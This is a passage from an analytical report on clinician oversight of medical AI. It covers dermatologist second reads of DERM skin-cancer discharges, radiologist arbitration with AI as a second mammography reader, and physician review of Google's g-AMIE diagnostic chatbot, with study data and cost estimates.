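Changing the software shouldn't change how many referred patients have cancer. A shift in GPs' referral habits might explain a drop at one trust, but a shift at both just as the software changed would be odd. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients from the later period were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, and that the study had counted them as benign.

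Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in their *Response*, rejected the last part because they had put patients with pending results in the "non-discharge" group and had not treated them as benign. But they agreed that delays explained the drop, that missing results could have biased the accuracy figures for the later period, and that more missed cancers might emerge. This matters for the second read because 464 of the 734 patients whose version B decisions were overturned were in the non-discharge group, and an unknown number of them had no final diagnosis yet.

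Missing results probably don't explain the whole difference between the two versions. Recorded cancers fell by roughly half. If the same share of results was missing among the second reader's cases, about seven cancers should still have been recorded. The true figure could be close to version A's only if results were especially slow for the patients the second reader sent on. That is possible, since hospitals may well biopsy the most suspicious lesions first, but neither side offers data on it.

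Later figures suggest that version B performed well, but slightly less well than in the original study. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), an assessment commissioned by NICE, used data that Skin Analytics supplied from Birmingham and west London up to September 2023. Walton and colleagues assumed from the dates that all of it came from version B. DERM had given a cancer label to 96.1% of the cancers in this larger set, compared with 246 of 248 (99%) for version B in the original study. Not every patient whose cancer lacked a cancer label would have been discharged, because the pathway also keeps patients with precancerous labels.

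Thomas and colleagues reply that sensitivity was also strong during version A's period, which missing results did not affect. It was, but version A was the one whose discharges included 12 cancers, so anyone who relies on its record can't also claim that the second read finds nothing.

Anderson and colleagues had two other complaints. They objected that the study left out a quarter of referrals without explanation, which could have made the software look better if the hard cases were among them. The reply breaks down the 3,575 exclusions, including 786 lesions that were too large, 693 that were open or ulcerated, 588 with hair, tattoos or scars in the way, and 498 with network or image-quality problems. It says that using a device only on the cases it is licensed for is not selection bias. This is a fair answer on safety, because a dermatologist saw every excluded patient. But it doesn't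 make the accuracy figures apply to all referrals, which is why Walton and colleagues rated the study at high risk of selection bias.

The remaining complaint was that the specificity figures leave out atypical moles, which are hard to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, version B classified only 78 of 193 atypical moles as non-malignant. Thomas and colleagues reply that even pathologists disagree about these moles and that the pathway deliberately keeps them. The complaint concerns how many false alarms DERM raises and has little bearing on whether anyone should check the discharges.

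Both the commentary and the reply have little evidence about the 2,027 patients, across both versions, whom the second reader agreed to discharge. Thomas and colleagues found none who had come back with cancer in the same lesion, but a patient with a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma could easily come back after the study's follow-up ended. In all the DERM studies that Walton and colleagues reviewed, patients whom a dermatologist discharged had no further tests. Dermatologists do miss cancers in photographs. The reply itself cites an estimate that remote assessment detects 94.9% of them and so misses about one in 20.

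### Greater Manchester's first three months

Earnshaw and colleagues studied the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their own hospital trust in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. As in Birmingham, a dermatologist reviewed every discharge that DERM proposed.

| Stage | Lesions or patients |
| --- | --- |
| Lesions in the study | 1,230 |
| Sent straight to an in-person dermatologist | 711 |
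| Reviewed remotely because the image was unsuitable for DERM | 208 |
| Reviewed remotely with a DERM diagnosis | 311 |
| — of these 311, discharged by the reviewer | 231 |
| — sent on to an in-person dermatologist | 80 |
| — biopsied | 35 |
| — cancer that DERM had called benign | 4 |

The four cancers were one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. The reviewers overturned 26% of the DERM diagnoses they checked, compared with 39% in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Of the patients they sent on, 5% had cancer, compared with 2.1% for version A. With only four cancers, some of the difference could be luck.

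The second read covered only lesions DERM had labelled benign, so it could not catch the study's most dangerous error, which was labelling cancers as actinic keratosis. DERM did this with three of the 711 lesions that went straight to an in-person appointment, and one of the three was an invasive melanoma. The patients still saw a dermatologist because this trust sends people with that label to clinic. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a trust which gives actinic keratosis low priority could delay such a patient considerably.

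The study also compared DERM's labels with the dermatologists' own diagnoses. For 318 lesions that went straight to clinic and then had a biopsy, Earnshaw and colleagues checked both against the pathology result:

| | DERM | In-person dermatologist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact diagnosis correct | 91 (29%) | 196 (62%) |
| Right family of lesion | 164 (52%) | 240 (75%) |

For example, melanoma would be a "right family" answer for a lesion that proved to be a harmless mole, because both arise from the same kind of cell. For comparison, GPs had named the exact diagnosis in 71 of 316 referrals (22%).

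DERM reports the worst plausible diagnosis rather than the likeliest, so it will often be wrong about the exact disease, as Earnshaw and colleagues acknowledge. Its low figure of 29% is a good reason for a dermatologist to ignore the specific label, but it is very little evidence of whether DERM can safely send people home.

Sensitivity is more relevant to discharge, and DERM's was higher than the dermatologists', at 95.3% against 88.5%. These figures cover all 353 biopsied lesions, including the 35 from the second read. The published percentages imply that 148 of the lesions were cancers, of which DERM missed seven by labelling four as benign and three as actinic keratosis. If only the "benign" labels count as misses, because only those would have led to discharge, its sensitivity was about 97%.

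In the dermatologists' 88.5% figure, a cancer counts as missed if the dermatologist's first-listed diagnosis was something harmless, which happened with about 17 cancers. But the dermatologist was worried enough to have each of those lesions biopsied, so none of the 17 was missed in the usual sense of going undiagnosed. Because the study included only biopsied lesions, its data can't show how often dermatologists failed to biopsy a cancer. The data can also leave out cancers that DERM missed, because those were included only if a reviewer overturned the discharge and another dermatologist then ordered a biopsy. None of the 231 discharged patients had a biopsy.

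The in-person dermatologists in the comparison also weren't independent of DERM, because they could see its label before giving their own diagnosis. They saw only patients who had already been through triage. Earnshaw and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not like for like.

### Reviews per cancer found

Dividing the number of discharges reviewed by the number of cancers confirmed shows roughly how many second reads it takes to find one cancer. Two of the records below come from Thomas and colleagues and one from Earnshaw and colleagues. The fourth comes from a government-commissioned evaluation of four sites, which NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research body, summarises in *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*. The summary reports 754 overturned discharges, 36% of those reviewed, which implies about 2,100 reviews.

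| Record | Reviews | Sent on to a hospital dermatologist | Cancers | Reviews per cancer | Patients sent on per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater Manchester | 311 | 80 | 4 | 78 | 20 |
| Version A, two trusts | 1,561 | 583 | 12 | 130 | 49 |
| Four-site evaluation | About 2,100 | 754 | 7 | About 300 | 108 |
| Version B, two trusts | 1,783 | 734 | 0 | None found | None found |

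The ratios are imprecise because they are based on few cancers. Greater Manchester's true ratio could plausibly be from 30 to 280 reviews per cancer, and version A's from 75 to 250. Version B's count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about one cancer per 500 reviews.

The ratio is also easy to misread because it depends on how many cancers the software lets through, how many of those the reviewer notices and how many of those the hospital then confirms. A high number of reviews per cancer could mean that the software lets few cancers through, but it could equally mean that the reviewer misses many or that the biopsies are late. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, where 1 in 367 discharged patients had cancer and the reviewer caught 80% of them, a reviewer would read about 460 discharges for each cancer found. The three records with any cancers all had fewer reviews per cancer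 than that, which suggests that real discharges contained more cancer than the example assumed.

At NICE's listed price of £17 per read, the reads alone would cost about £1,300 per cancer in Greater Manchester, £2,200 with version A and £5,100 in the four-site evaluation. The hospital's time would add to this cost. For each cancer in the four-site evaluation, hospital dermatologists assessed 108 patients whose recommended discharge had been overturned. They discharged 41% of these patients.

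NIHR ARC KSS reports that most of the seven cancers were low-risk basal cell carcinomas. In its cost-benefit model, every £1 spent on DERM in hospital pathways returned £1.70, or £2.00 without the second read. In the community clinic, where the data were more limited, removing the second read reduced the return from £1.10 to £1.00. In a separate model that also counted patients' health, dropping the second read slightly lowered costs and slightly improved health at every site. The health result deserves little weight because the evaluators had limited data on the harm that missed cancers do, and they called that part of the study broadly inconclusive.

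The evaluators also interviewed staff and patients, who found the second read reassuring. Some staff did not want to lose it yet. Walton and colleagues report that only 17% of the consultants surveyed in Leicestershire agreed that nobody needed to review the lesions DERM classified as benign. The survey's response rate was not available, and its percentages would fit a group as small as six.

### Why the two papers disagree

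The disagreement is partly factual. Thomas and colleagues rely on version B, and 1,783 reviews of its discharges found no cancers. Earnshaw and colleagues found four cancers in 311 reviews in Greater Manchester. If the underlying rate were the same in both groups, the chance of all four falling in the Greater Manchester group would be about 1 in 2,000, so something other than luck must have differed.

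Pending biopsies may explain the difference. A software change may also explain it, because Skin Analytics told Walton and colleagues that the NHS had moved to a newer version with different thresholds, and Greater Manchester started later still. The reviewers may also have differed in skill, or the patients in how often they had cancer. The published data can't separate these explanations, but they show that a clean result at two trusts in 2022 was not a safe guide to what a second read would find at a different trust in 2024.

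The papers also judge the software by different standards. Thomas and colleagues ask whether DERM meets its targets, which are to flag at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas. Software can meet those targets and still miss cancers that a second reader would catch, as version A did. Earnshaw and colleagues focus on the cancers the second reader catches. The review found four cancers in cases that DERM would have discharged, so they write that removing it "may be premature". By that standard, almost any software would need a second reader indefinitely, since no triage tool catches everything. But a hospital that looked only at the targets could drop a reviewer who was finding cancers every month.

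Neither paper answers the better question of what else the hospital could do with the dermatologists' time. Earnshaw and colleagues say that health economics is outside their study's scope, and Thomas and colleagues say that their economic analysis is still under way.

Three of the first paper's six authors worked for Skin Analytics, including the two who wrote the original draft. The company can sell a cheaper and less labour-intensive product if hospitals drop the second read, which is a reason to check the paper's reasoning. The weak point is the step from an incomplete count of zero to "sufficient evidence". The reported counts look sound, and they include 12 cancers that don't help the company's case. Earnshaw and colleagues also have some stake in the result, because they are hospital dermatologists assessing software that could take over some of their profession's work.

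Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and 900 hospital dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. At £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 reads. Those reads would find about 45 cancers at Greater Manchester's rate, 27 at version A's, 12 at the four-site evaluation's and possibly none at version B's. If the true number is 12 and nearly all are basal cell carcinomas, giving the 900 appointments to patients still waiting to be seen would probably do more good than the second reads. If it is 45 and one in four is a squamous cell carcinoma, the case for keeping the second read is much stronger.

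Hospitals can narrow that range only while someone still checks the cases DERM would discharge. All 18 trusts in south-east England are now starting to use DERM without a dermatologist's review, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). They will have to look for missed cancers in later medical records. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit plans to use such records in *REAL-DERM*, an independent NHS study still being set up, to compare at least 100,000 patients from DERM pathways with as many from pathways without AI.

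## Radiologists settle disagreements between a human reader and the machine

Unlike in the skin cancer pathway, two people already read every mammogram in NHS breast screening, and the proposal is to replace one of them with software. When the software and the remaining reader disagree, other clinicians make the final decision, so the benefit of the software depends on how they respond to its recommendations.

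### Two readers, then arbitration

The official guidance for England, *Breast screening*, requires double reading. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman, and each screening service sets its own rule for which cases go to arbitration. Some services arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others, typically those trying to lower a high recall rate, also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. The arbitrator can be one experienced reader or a small panel.

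Arbitrators mostly see women whom at least one reader has flagged. The guidance notes that they can therefore cut unnecessary recalls but can't increase sensitivity. An AI second reader can lead to earlier diagnoses only if it flags cancers that a human second reader would have cleared and the arbitrators then agree with it.

The guidance also says that readers should have the woman's previous mammograms from the same service. A radiologist can use these to check whether a suspicious patch is new or has looked the same for years. Researchers have tested Google's mammography system and a program called Mia on NHS mammograms, and both systems analysed only the current mammogram.

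### The AI's lead before and after arbitration

Warren and colleagues tested the whole process with Google's mammography system. They used past mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 50,000 women at two London screening centres. The software could not process 4,354 of them, for reasons such as breast implants or a non-standard number of images. After all exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

The researchers ran each woman's case through two versions of the pathway. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while Centre 2 arbitrated every proposed recall.

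Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers, working in pairs, then carried out the 8,732 arbitrations that these rules produced. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any prior images, then at the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or a copy of the mammogram on which the AI had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The software did not display a confidence level for each box.

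Follow-up lasted 39 months and included the next screening round. In that time, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer: 352 from the original screening, 136 with interval cancers and 235 from the next round. The table shows the share of each group that each arm would have recalled. "Before" counts a woman if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
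| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (false alarms) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged about 124 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, and the human arm flagged about 51. After arbitration, the numbers were about 31 and 21, so the difference fell from about 73 women to 10. Warren and colleagues conclude that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

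In both arms, the panels also dismissed about 7% of the cancers that the original screening had found. The AI can't be the main cause, since this also happened without it. Arbitrators evidently disagree fairly often about the same mammogram.

Overall, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arm easily met the study's standard of being no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. That standard is loose for specificity, because it would have allowed about 2,200 extra false alarms, but the AI arm had slightly fewer false alarms than the human arm.

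That small improvement came from Centre 1, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. The arbitration rule probably explains part of it. When two human readers at Centre 1 agreed on a recall, the woman went straight to the assessment clinic. The AI disagreed with the first reader more often, so a panel had to approve more of the proposed recalls.

### Were the panels wrong to overrule the AI?

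The panels overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or would be diagnosed with it within 39 months, which is about one incorrect dismissal for every 25 correct ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. The earlier deferral example treated it as 100 times worse. By that measure, accepting all these recalls would have been better if extra tests had found at least a quarter of the 93 cancers. But it would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and few assessment clinics could cope with that.

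It's also uncertain how many of the 93 cancers the tests would have found. Only 13 came from the original screening, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. Some of the later cancers may have been too small to diagnose at the original screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers in a Swiss screening programme from 2010 to 2019. Radiologists had discussed 26.1% of the women at a consensus meeting after the previous screening. About half of these women, or 13.5% of the total, had further tests that found no cancer. Human panels therefore dismiss some women who are later diagnosed with cancer even when no AI is involved, and a recall doesn't guarantee a diagnosis.

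Google staff have described the results more confidently. Xi and Golden (2026) write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on the 93 cancers. Matias and Shetty (2026) emphasise in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* that the AI identified 25% of interval cancers that screening had missed, though they mention that panels sometimes overruled it. But the 25% figure is for the AI reading alone. In the only test with real arbitrators, the AI arm ended up recalling 8.8% of interval cancers.

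### Why the panels dismissed correct recalls

A panel had a good reason to reject many of the 93 recalls, which was that the AI had pointed at the wrong thing. Experts who knew where the cancer was could mark its location for 84 of the women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
| --- | --- |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
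| Only the wrong place | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the AI correctly recommended a recall but gave the panel no usable evidence for it. The panel looked inside the box, presumably saw nothing worrying, and sent the women home. This problem was common with cancers that appeared later, called interval cancers. The AI flagged 27% of the women who had them but marked the cancer itself in only 16%.

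Even when the AI had marked the cancer, other boxes could distract from it. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer and 0.12 among women without it. Without a score for each box, a panel couldn't tell which one the software rated most suspicious.

Prior images also seem to have played a part. About 70 of the 93 women (75.3%) had them, compared with 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. The pair said the prior images had changed their decision for 65.7% of those 70 women (the paper's discussion section gives 71%). Comparison with an older scan may therefore have contributed to the dismissal of about 46 cancers, half of the total.

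But the pairs also said that prior images swayed their decisions in 60% of all the AI-arm cases that had them, or roughly 1,600 decisions, which is almost as often as in the 93 cases. If most of the 1,600 decisions correctly dismissed false alarms, hiding the prior images to catch some of the 46 cancers would do more harm than good.

A finding that hasn't changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, though a slow-growing tumour can also look unchanged over that time. The companion study to Warren and colleagues' *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives some idea of how much prior images help human readers. It compared Google's system with the original readers of 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services. At a woman's first screening, when nobody had prior images, the first human reader recommended recalling 11.8% of women and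 the AI flagged 7.1%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. At later screenings, the AI had a higher recall rate than the human readers. The software can't rule out an old, stable finding, so arbitrators have to.

The readers were "somewhat" or "very" dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. This is harder to interpret because they gave the rating while making the decision. A pair that has just rejected the AI's recommendation will naturally rate it poorly, so the 87% mostly reflects their disagreement with the AI and doesn't explain it.

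In a survey at the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered "somewhat trusted" the tool, four trusted it moderately, one trusted it a lot and one not at all. Twelve called it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium, which are often harmless), and twelve called it unreliable when there were prior images. These complaints match the errors in the data fairly well, and Google could do more about them than about a general distrust of machines.

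Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to prior images, reducing the number of false boxes, and showing a confidence value for each remaining box. They also suggest giving readers feedback on actual outcomes so they learn when the software tends to be right. They raise the option of sending the AI's most confident cases to recall without arbitration. None of these changes has been tested in a comparable way.

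### The extra arbitration and the time saved

Replacing the second reader halves the number of ordinary readings but creates more disagreements:

| | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary readings | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations at Centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations at Centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |
| All arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |

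Centre 2 had a smaller increase because it was already arbitrating every recall that either human reader proposed. The increase at both centres may also be partly due to the AI reaching its decision without knowing the first reader's. According to the companion study, human second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision, and some probably went along with it in borderline cases.

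To estimate the time saved, Warren and colleagues assumed that one arbitration takes as much reader time as five ordinary readings. They report a saving of 36% at Centre 1, 44% at Centre 2 and 40% overall. But the counts in the table don't give those results:

Human arm: 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449

AI arm: 45,602 + 5 × 5,283 = 72,017

The saving is about 34%, or about 31% once two humans read the 4,354 mammograms that the AI couldn't process. The companion study, which made the same assumption and included the mammograms its AI couldn't process, modelled a 60.3% increase in arbitration readings and a 32.1% saving in total reading time. A service planning its staffing should probably use a figure of about a third rather than the 40% that Google has publicised.

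The factor of five comes from an older UK study that timed arbitration at 132 seconds and a single reading at 25. At the Aberdeen centre in the GEMINI study, described below, ordinary readings took 30–60 seconds and arbitrations 60–120. If an arbitration takes twice as much reader time as a reading, Warren and colleagues' counts give a saving of 43%. If it takes ten times as much, perhaps because two people discuss the case at length, the saving is 22%. The saving disappears if it takes about 25 times as much.

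Arbitration can also require more senior staff than reading. Under the *Breast screening* guidance, two advanced radiographers can double read a mammogram, but a single arbitrator must be a consultant-level reader. In a service that relies heavily on radiographers, AI could reduce the reading they do while adding arbitrations for the most senior staff. The total hours saved would then overstate the relief for consultants.

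### What a human second reader finds that the AI does not

The companion study also used the same 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers each pair of readers flagged. The first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had both cleared. The two human readers flagged 40 that the first reader and the AI had both cleared. Those 40 would never have reached an arbitrator if arbitration had depended on the AI arm's readings.

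The researchers classed 35 of the 40 cancers, and 215 of the 231, as higher-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade in situ. Most of the cancers the AI missed were therefore serious.

The net gain of 191 and the study's reported 17.7–20.2% rise in cancer detection, which varies with the arbitration rule, come from a simulation that stopped before arbitration. Warren and colleagues' panels removed most of the AI's lead at arbitration, so a service should not expect to find close to 18% more cancers.

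Arbitration would also have reduced the 40. In Warren and colleagues' study, the first reader and the AI together missed only about three of the 352 cancers found at the original screening. If the other services were similar, most of the 40 were probably future cancers that one human reader had noticed and an arbitrator had then dismissed. Far fewer than 40 women would likely have had their diagnosis delayed.

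A smaller German study shows which cancers might be missed if software replaced a human reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara, the program used in MASAI, to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the software flagged were of a slower-growing type. Replacing one human reader with the software would have found the ten cancers that only it flagged but missed four or five others. The numbers are small, but counting only how many cancers are gained and lost, and not how aggressive they are, could make the replacement look better than it is.

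### Asking again after the scan is cleared

The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept both human readers and used the AI's result only at the end. It covered 10,889 women in Aberdeen in 2023 and used Mia, software made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again with the suspicious areas outlined.

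This happened to 1,345 women, or 12.4% of the total. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the number found by 10.4%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade. An arbitrator had already cleared four of the 11 women during ordinary arbitration.

The reviews were quick. Excluding ten cases with no recorded time, they broke down like this:

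| Length of review | Women | Recalled | Cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| Over 2 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |

About 90% took no longer than an ordinary reading. The readers may still have been careful, since they had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, and a comparison with a prior image can settle an obvious case in seconds. The most common reason for a dismissal was that the area hadn't changed noticeably since the last mammogram, which accounted for 53.6% of the 1,290 dismissals. In another 30.2% the area looked benign, and in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel.

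Panels in other countries have handled cases differently when only the AI flagged them. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study and Lehnen and colleagues both sent such cases to a consensus meeting. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the Swedish rates.

| Study | AI-only flags that led to recall | Recalled women with cancer | Flags reviewed per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
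| GEMINI | 4.1% | 20% | 122 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 4.6% | 22% | About 99 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 17% | 7% | 86 |

The German panels recalled about four times as large a share of flagged women as GEMINI's reviewers, but found only 1.4 times as many cancers per flag. The German software flagged a smaller share of all women, so the cases it flagged were probably more suspicious. This suggests that GEMINI's reviewers did not dismiss many cancers that immediate tests would have found.

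In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, about three times the rate for women flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a lone radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged only by the AI. An AI-only flag was therefore about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. Panels may have trusted colleagues too much, the software too little, or both, but these rates aren't enough to tell, because they don't show how many of the women who weren't recalled had cancer.

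### Finding out which dismissals were mistakes

GEMINI's published results also include no follow-up for interval cancers, although its reviewers dismissed the AI's flags for 1,290 women. The researchers plan to get these data from the centre's routine audit. The last women in the study reached three years of follow-up in October 2026, so that period has only just ended.

In Warren and colleagues' data, about 3.3% of the women whose AI recall a panel dismissed had cancer within 39 months, excluding cancers found at the original screening. As a rough estimate, the same rate would mean later diagnoses for about 43 of GEMINI's 1,290 women. If the AI's flags were unrelated to cancer risk, the number would be about 10, because some women in any group of that size develop cancer. Aberdeen's rates may differ, but a result near 10 would largely support the reviewers' decisions, while one near 40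 would mean that the AI had identified women at much higher risk.

Even if the result were near 40, radiologists could count a dismissal as a mistake only after checking whether the cancer grew in the area the AI had outlined and whether the 2023 mammogram showed enough to justify a recall. Researchers could also compare cancer rates by the recorded reason for dismissal. If women with "unchanged" findings get cancer as often as the other dismissed women, lack of change is a weaker reason for overturning the AI than radiologists assume.

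### Seventeen ways to use the same software

GEMINI also compared 17 arrangements. Only the extra review ran live, and the researchers simulated the others from decisions the human readers and the software had already made. Two arrangements used the extra review alone, at different thresholds. In five, the AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first, and the other ten combined this with the extra review.

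| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra review only, as used live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra review only, stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces second reader when it agrees with the first, strictest threshold | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI replaces second reader only when both clear the scan, sensitive threshold | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
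| The row above plus the live extra review (main arrangement) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Three similar combinations with other thresholds | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |
| Six other combinations | +6.6% to +10.4% | +2.7% to +12.0% | −19% to −40% |

The table leaves out three of the five arrangements without an extra review. In the main arrangement, a second person still reads every scan that either the first reader or the AI flags as suspicious. The savings come from the many scans that neither flags. Recalls stay level because the second reader no longer raises false alarms on those scans, which offsets the 55 women recalled after the extra review.

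The 31% saving assumes one person does each extra review. GEMINI used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The simulations also assume first readers would behave the same way if they knew no colleague would read most of the scans they cleared.

GEMINI's extra review found one more cancer per 1,000 women, while Warren and colleagues' AI arm found only about 0.2 more per 1,000 after arbitration. The different software and the timing of the AI's opinion may explain some of the gap, and the way each study counted cancers also affects it. Women recalled in GEMINI were actually tested, which can find cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for many years. Warren and colleagues counted a cancer only if it was found within 39 months without the AI's help. GEMINI's figure may therefore include some cancers that would never have caused trouble, and Warren and colleagues'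 may leave out some worth finding.

The EDITH trial should give a more direct answer. Its researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 UK centres, and NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has started in Cambridge. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), they will randomly assign clinic days to ordinary double reading, AI as the second reader, or AI triage. In the triage group, the AI's score decides whether a scan gets one reader or two, as in MASAI, and scans with very high scores always go to arbitration. The researchers will count an AI arrangement as a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. AI as a second reader would fall well short if EDITH's arbitrators behave like the pairs in Warren and colleagues'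 study. The main analysis will come before the interval cancer results, so the first findings will show how often arbitrators overrule the AI but not how many of the women they send home later develop cancer.

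## A physician approves a chatbot's findings before the patient hears them

A radiologist who arbitrates a screening case looks at the same mammogram as the software. But a chatbot also gathers the evidence, because it chooses which questions to ask the patient. A physician who checks its work afterwards therefore reviews both the interview and the chatbot's decision.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes one way for Google's medical chatbot to work under a physician's review. The chatbot takes the patient's history but gives no individual advice. A physician later reads the case, corrects it and decides whether the patient should receive the proposed diagnosis and plan. Because the physician checks every case, this saves time only if reviewing an interview is faster than conducting one.

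### From interview to approval

The chatbot, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's experimental system for medical conversations. It interviews the patient by text in three stages. It first asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it can list some possible diagnoses. It then asks narrower questions to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will see the conversation.

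A second AI component checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. Such advice means a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, test or referral. If the component finds any, it tries up to three times to rewrite the reply. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

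After the conversation, a third component writes a SOAP note, a standard medical summary with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses with reasons (assessment), and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient.

The physician then opens a review screen that Google designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the drafted message, but not the transcript. To finish, the physician either sends the message, with or without edits, or requests a follow-up consultation with the patient.

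### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios played by actors. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (both can diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision). The human interviewers also had to withhold advice, write a SOAP note and draft a message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing which interviewer had handled them, and 19 others rated the results.

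| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
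| Evaluators rated the reviewed case favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The guardrail mostly kept g-AMIE from giving advice. Evaluators thought six of its 60 interviews might have contained advice, but none definitely did. In a typical borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

The comparison with humans probably favors g-AMIE. The clinicians had not been trained to work this way, and physicians especially are used to giving advice as they go. One physician told a patient that blood tests were on the way and that the dose of an epilepsy drug needed adjusting, before any reviewer had seen the case. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well these clinicians normally work.

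### What the reviewers' edits did

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message in 56 cases and asked for a follow-up in four. In half the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan. They commonly recommended more urgent care, removed details the AI had made up, or shortened the note.

The independent evaluators were less impressed, judging that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. In the management plan, edits tended to make the proposed tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better. The evaluators considered the reviewer's overall decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 26 of the 60 they thought the reviewer had edited the message badly.

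Some of this may not be the reviewers' fault. A list of diagnoses that is already good has more room to get worse than to improve. The evaluators also knew the correct diagnosis, which the reviewers didn't, and the two groups may have had different ideas of a good note. For example, reviewers often cut g-AMIE's explanation of its diagnoses to shorten the note, and an evaluator could reasonably have wanted it kept.

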